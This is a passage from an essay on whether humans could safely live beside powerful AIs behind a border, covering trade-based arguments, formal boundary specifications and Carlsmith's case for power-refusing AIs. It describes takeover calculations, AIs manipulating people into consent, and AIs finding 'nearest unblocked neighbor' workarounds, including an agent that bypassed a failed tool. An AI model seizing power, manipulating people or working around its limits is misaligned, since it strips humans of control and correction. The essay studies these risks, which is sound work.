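Matthew Barnett, who has written about the economics of advanced AI, makes a broader case for compromise. He points out that an AI might do what someone wants because it shares their values or because the two have made a bargain. A paper-clip maximizer could work for wages and spend them on paper clips. Humans would start with most of the capital and could live on the income. Barnett thinks AIs would leave that wealth alone partly because they would inherit our legal traditions, and partly because each AI would become obsolete one day, so a rule that let the new generation rob the old would eventually hurt those who had benefited from it.

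One critic replied that an AI able to make 10²² paper clips by taking over the world, but only 10¹⁸ by working within the law, would choose a takeover with a 10% chance of success. If failure left it with nothing, any chance above one in 10,000 would be enough. Barnett accepted that this could be true but saw no reason to think it would be, since war is wasteful and the United States generally does better by trading with small countries than by invading them. The comparison supports him less if an AI can fight with little waste and put everything it seizes to better use. Another critic doubted that the fear of growing old would restrain AIs for long, because once some generation of AIs learned to align its successors with itself, it would have nothing to fear from them.

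Critics also compared how AI might treat us with how we treat animals. Farm animals live with a much stronger species that needs things from them, and most people would not call the result a fair bargain. Dogs and cats have done better, but largely by adapting to what we want. Barnett answered that animals do not share our laws or culture and can't agree to contracts. He argued that anyone who explains our treatment of animals by power alone must also explain why people don't routinely seize the property of pensioners or small nations.

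That answer is reasonable for humans who are part of the AIs' society, but much weaker for humans behind a border. If people shared no courts, contracts or culture with AIs, they would have lost most of what, on Barnett's account, distinguishes them from animals. One sympathetic commenter mentioned the sixteenth-century conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have bought large areas of land for small amounts of manufactured goods, but they often took it by force from people who were fully able to bargain. The commenter thought better communication might make trade with AIs easier.

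*Liberalism Forever* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from history. Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated power, and concluded that only a radical transition could solve them. The essay argues that he was wrong because property rights, freedom of contract and democracy kept industrial nations from the worst outcomes. But nineteenth-century workers could strike, and factory owners had no machines that could replace all of them. The example supports bringing AIs under liberal institutions while people still have that kind of leverage, but it is weaker evidence of what those institutions could do once that leverage is gone.

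### Drawing the line around people

If AIs had no lasting selfish reason to spare us, designers would have to give them another reason, though it might be much simpler than full human values. The AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple have suggested specifying boundaries that an AI must not violate, such as those around people's bodies and homes.

Critch describes boundaries mathematically, starting from the way a cell's membrane separates it from its surroundings. In a simplified version, a boundary is intact over a short time if

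*P*(inside next | inside now, boundary now, outside now) = *P*(inside next | inside now, boundary now).

The condition means that once we know the state of the inside and the boundary, learning about the outside doesn't help us predict what the inside will do next. Influences from outside have to pass through the boundary first. For a person, the boundary would include the skin, eyes and ears. A beam of X-rays violates the condition because it changes cells deep in the body without first changing anything at the skin. Dalrymple hopes designers can write conditions like this into a formal specification and check an AI's plans against it.

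Designers who had located a boundary would still have to decide which crossings to forbid. A knife and a friendly remark both come from outside and pass through part of the boundary. Designers would need to add that people willingly take in food, air and speech but not knives, and some of the hardest cases involve things that enter by these permitted routes.

Pollution from a factory on the AIs' side can drift across the border, where people breathe it in. A rule that nothing may cross would forbid the factory, but it would also forbid almost everything else, since every machine gives off heat. The designers might therefore let each factory send one unit of a chemical across per year, knowing that people can tolerate 100. This works for up to 100 factories, but 1,000 would send across ten times as much as people can tolerate. A limit on the total would be safer, but the AIs would then need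 a way to divide it among themselves and to stop any factory that exceeded its share.

The designers also have to choose the limit. An amount that is harmless to most adults may be dangerous to a child with asthma, so they need to know how human bodies work and decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a narrow question about human values.

Sanctions or trade might control pollution instead. Thompson argues that the threat of punishment can discourage an AI from polluting, and that a patient AI with an interest in human output will choose a sustainable level of pollution. He suggests that even an AI that wants nothing humans make might accept a bribe to pollute less, though it is hard to see what humans could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

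The reader of "Chalmers Reply #2" describes a case that makes the problem worse. Since machines do better without oxygen, 100 trillion AIs vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They promise to supply oxygen to everyone now alive, but people born later must pay for theirs. The 10 billion humans have 0.01% of the votes. No AI has entered a home or touched anyone, and everyone has followed the same law, as Hanson recommended. To protect people, a boundary would have to include the air around them, and AIs could not be allowed to move it by majority vote.

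An AI could also obey every rule about bodies and homes while persuading people to hand over their land or open a border. Requiring their consent would not be enough, because the AI might have talked them into it. The designers would need to distinguish informing someone from manipulating them, which depends on what people would accept after careful thought. They could avoid having to draw that distinction by banning all communication, but then people would lose the trade that might have given the AI a reason to keep the peace.

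### How exact must respect be?

An AI is minimally aligned with people if it respects a border even when it would benefit from crossing. An AI that stays back only because it would lose more than it gained does not meet this standard, since its restraint depends on outside constraints and it will cross when they weaken. Respecting a border is therefore a small part of alignment, and premise 4 depends on it wherever law and trade fail.

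Whether this small piece is easier to instil than full human values depends on how exact it has to be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, but wrote only for himself. He accepts that current training methods may produce AIs with strange, inhuman motives. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would leave a world almost worthless by human standards. But he thinks we can avoid building AIs whose goals we would have to trust that far. We could instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he believes leaves more room for error.

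He compares the AI to an image classifier, which can recognize cats in a way quite unlike ours and make mistakes no human would make, yet still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI's reasons for staying behind a border could be very odd, as long as it stays there in the situations it actually faces.

Carlsmith's kind of refusal concerns actions rather than results. An agent that refuses to lie will not tell one lie now even to prevent itself from telling five later. Likewise, an AI that respected a border would refuse any action that crosses it. That is safer than an AI with the goal of minimizing crossings, which might invade and lock everyone indoors to prevent later ones.

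Carlsmith names four things that influence whether an AI goes rogue: how satisfied it is with its permitted options, how much it wants the power it could gain, how strongly it objects to the methods, and how much it fears failure. A large territory of its own might make it more satisfied. Suppose an AI would still gain 20 units by crossing the border, and its objection to crossing weighs 15. If it has a 10% chance of failing and would lose 100 if it failed, the expected loss is 10. The total against crossing is 25, so the AI stays. Once it is strong enough to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, the total falls to 16 and it crosses, although its motives are the same. For the border to last as AIs grow stronger, their objection to crossing would have to outweigh anything they could gain by it.

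An AI that strongly objects to entering human territory might still affect it in ways the objection doesn't cover. It might dim the sunlight over the territory, or pay a human to carry something across the border. Carlsmith discusses this problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an AI that won't use a forbidden method finds a similar one that its rule allows. The OpenAI agent that wrote its own code when its search tool failed did something similar, although it was working around a technical restriction, not a motive. A list of forbidden methods protects us less the more methods an AI has, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

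Carlsmith thinks developers have had some success getting today's models to behave well in unfamiliar situations. He suggests that training on human writing helps, because models learn early what people mean by words such as "honesty". A model could likewise learn what people mean by trespassing, though it might understand the idea without caring about it. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, when people can still restrict their opportunities to go rogue. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien motives to turn down chances to seize power. If people ever have to try this, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement. Under the separation argument, people would rely on such refusals permanently.

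An AI that merely refused to cross would also have no reason to stop other AIs from crossing. The border would need guards that care whether anyone gets through. If they cared about this over centuries, they would have the kind of long-term goal that Carlsmith wants to avoid. His alternative is an AI that pursues such outcomes only because humans have instructed it to, and that accepts correction when it goes wrong. People behind a complete barrier could not give it new instructions or correct it.
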